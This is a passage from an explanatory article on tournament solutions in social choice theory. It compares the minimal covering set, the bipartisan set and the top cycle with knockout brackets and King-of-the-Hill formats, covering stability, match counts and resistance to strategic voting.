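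The minimal covering set, which Bhaskar Dutta introduced in 1988, corrects this. It is the smallest group of teams such that any single outsider added to it is covered by some member within the enlarged group. In the five-team example, the group is {1, 2, 4}. If 3 joins, 2 covers it, and if 5 joins, 1 covers it. Dutta proved that every tournament has exactly one minimal covering set, and that all its members are uncovered in the full field.

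The bipartisan set, which contains the teams with a positive chance in the maximal lottery, always lies within the minimal covering set. In the five-team example, it is also {1, 2, 4}. In Moulin's 13-team example, both sets are {b, c, d}, so both exclude the Copeland winner.

Both sets have a property called stability, which implies idempotency. If a group of teams X belongs to two fields, a stable method selects X from each field exactly when it selects X from the two fields combined. Removing losers therefore never changes the set of winners. The uncovered set satisfies only part of this. Moulin notes that removing covered teams never makes a new team acceptable, but it can make an acceptable team unacceptable.

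One consistency condition is that a winner should still win if some of its rivals leave. No Condorcet-consistent method that uses only the results among the teams present can satisfy it. In a three-team cycle, whichever team wins has lost to one of the others. If the third team leaves, the winner faces only the team that beat it and must lose the title. The uncovered set is also not idempotent, which is a more serious fault because other methods avoid it.

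The stricter sets also have drawbacks. Suksompong cites a proof that any stable method must select at least half the alternatives on average in coin-toss tournaments. Brandt and colleagues report that no stable method always selects a smaller part of the bipartisan set. Requiring a champion from either set would rule out Randomized King-of-the-Hill, which selects team 3 with probability 1/15 in the five-team example. Team 3 can win if team 5 is the first prince, because team 5 then removes team 2 and leaves teams 1, 3 and 4 in a cycle.

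### Few matches, simple rules and an unbeaten champion

Organisers care about more than the quality of the winner. A bracket is easy to explain, takes $n-1$ matches and produces a champion that has beaten every opponent it faced. Suksompong also notes that fans love the "do-or-die" nature of knockouts.

A cover-consistent format can be almost as simple. Moulin describes a procedure that Shepsle and Weingast first studied for voting. In a version adapted to sport, the organizers put the teams in a random order, and the first team takes the lead. Each new team plays every team that has led so far, in the order they took the lead, and drops out as soon as it loses. If it beats them all, it becomes the new leader. The last leader is champion.

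This is Randomized King-of-the-Hill in another form, with the leaders as princes, so the champion is uncovered. As in a bracket, the champion has also beaten everyone it faced.

The main drawback is that many matches involve a team with nothing to gain, because a former leader can no longer win the title but may still have many matches to play. The first team in the order plays everyone, and unless it is strong, it soon loses the lead. It could then let a friendly team win without hurting its own chances. In a bracket, both teams in every match can still win the title.

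The number of matches also varies from one draw to the next, unlike in a bracket. That makes it harder to book venues, sell tickets and give players enough rest. These are good reasons to use a bracket in sport, but they don't apply to counting ranked ballots.

### What the top cycle offers a defender of brackets

Moulin calls it a "minimal rationality requirement" that every selected alternative belong to the top cycle, the smallest group whose members each beat every team outside it. A knockout bracket meets this requirement under every draw, so its defenders can claim that it never crowns a team that would lose to every other team.

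If a fan of an eliminated team objects, the organisers can also show who beat that team, who beat that opponent, and so on up to the champion. Spectators saw these matches, but they can't check whether the champion is covered without results that a knockout doesn't produce.

Belonging to the top cycle can be a very weak recommendation, though, because it can include the whole field or, in an election, a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same rival. Moulin considers the top cycle too large, and he also criticizes knockouts for letting a team win after beating no more than $\log_2 n$ others.

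Voting theory provides one argument for the top cycle over the uncovered set. Suppose a method selects a set of winners, and a chair whose preferences nobody knows then picks one of them. Brandt and colleagues report that if the method selects the whole top cycle, no voter can misreport a ranking in a way that might improve the outcome for them and cannot worsen it. No method that uses only the majority results and never selects Pareto-dominated candidates has this property, so cover consistency is incompatible with this protection against strategic voting.

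The uncovered set, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set have a weaker form of protection that the Copeland rule lacks. It applies when voters know nothing about how the chair will choose.

This argument supports selecting the entire top cycle. It does not extend to knockout votes, which pick only one member of it and can reward strategic voting, as voter R's choice in the three-voter election showed.
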